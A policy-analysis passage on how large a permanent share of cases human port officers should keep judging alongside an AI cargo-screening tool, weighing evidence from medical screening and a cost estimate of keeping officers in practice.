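The argument for letting the human share fall to zero is that people can make a good tool's results worse. Agarwal and colleagues' estimate for Sol shows this happening when people decide everything, and Amin and colleagues give a reason for it in their model. Medicine offers some support for automating a reading task. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). Keeping people on such a task on principle costs money and may reduce accuracy.

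The main argument for a permanent share is that it keeps officers in practice in case the tool fails. The port's 100 practice readings cost 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year. Suppose the tool fails for 30 days, and officers in practice find 20 more illicit consignments a day than officers out of practice. At 5,000 each, practice saves 3 million, so it pays if the yearly chance of such a failure is above about 12%. But if officers regain their skill after ten days back at work, practice saves only 1 million, and the chance has to exceed about 37%. The argument therefore depends mainly on how fast skill returns, which the colonoscopy studies leave open.

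The two arguments concern different activities, so officers can stop deciding a type of case and still judge a sample of it for practice and measurement. For spotting blurred X-ray images, where mistakes do little harm, the sample could shrink to almost nothing. The port should keep opening cargo at random for as long as smugglers can adapt, whether an officer or the tool reads the images. When a decision detains a traveller or stops someone's benefits, an officer should also remain available to hear new evidence and reverse it.

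The port should set the size of the permanent share by how many judgements its tests, practice and reserve require. If the share were a fixed percentage of all cases, officers would judge more cases as trade grew, whether or not they had anything to add.
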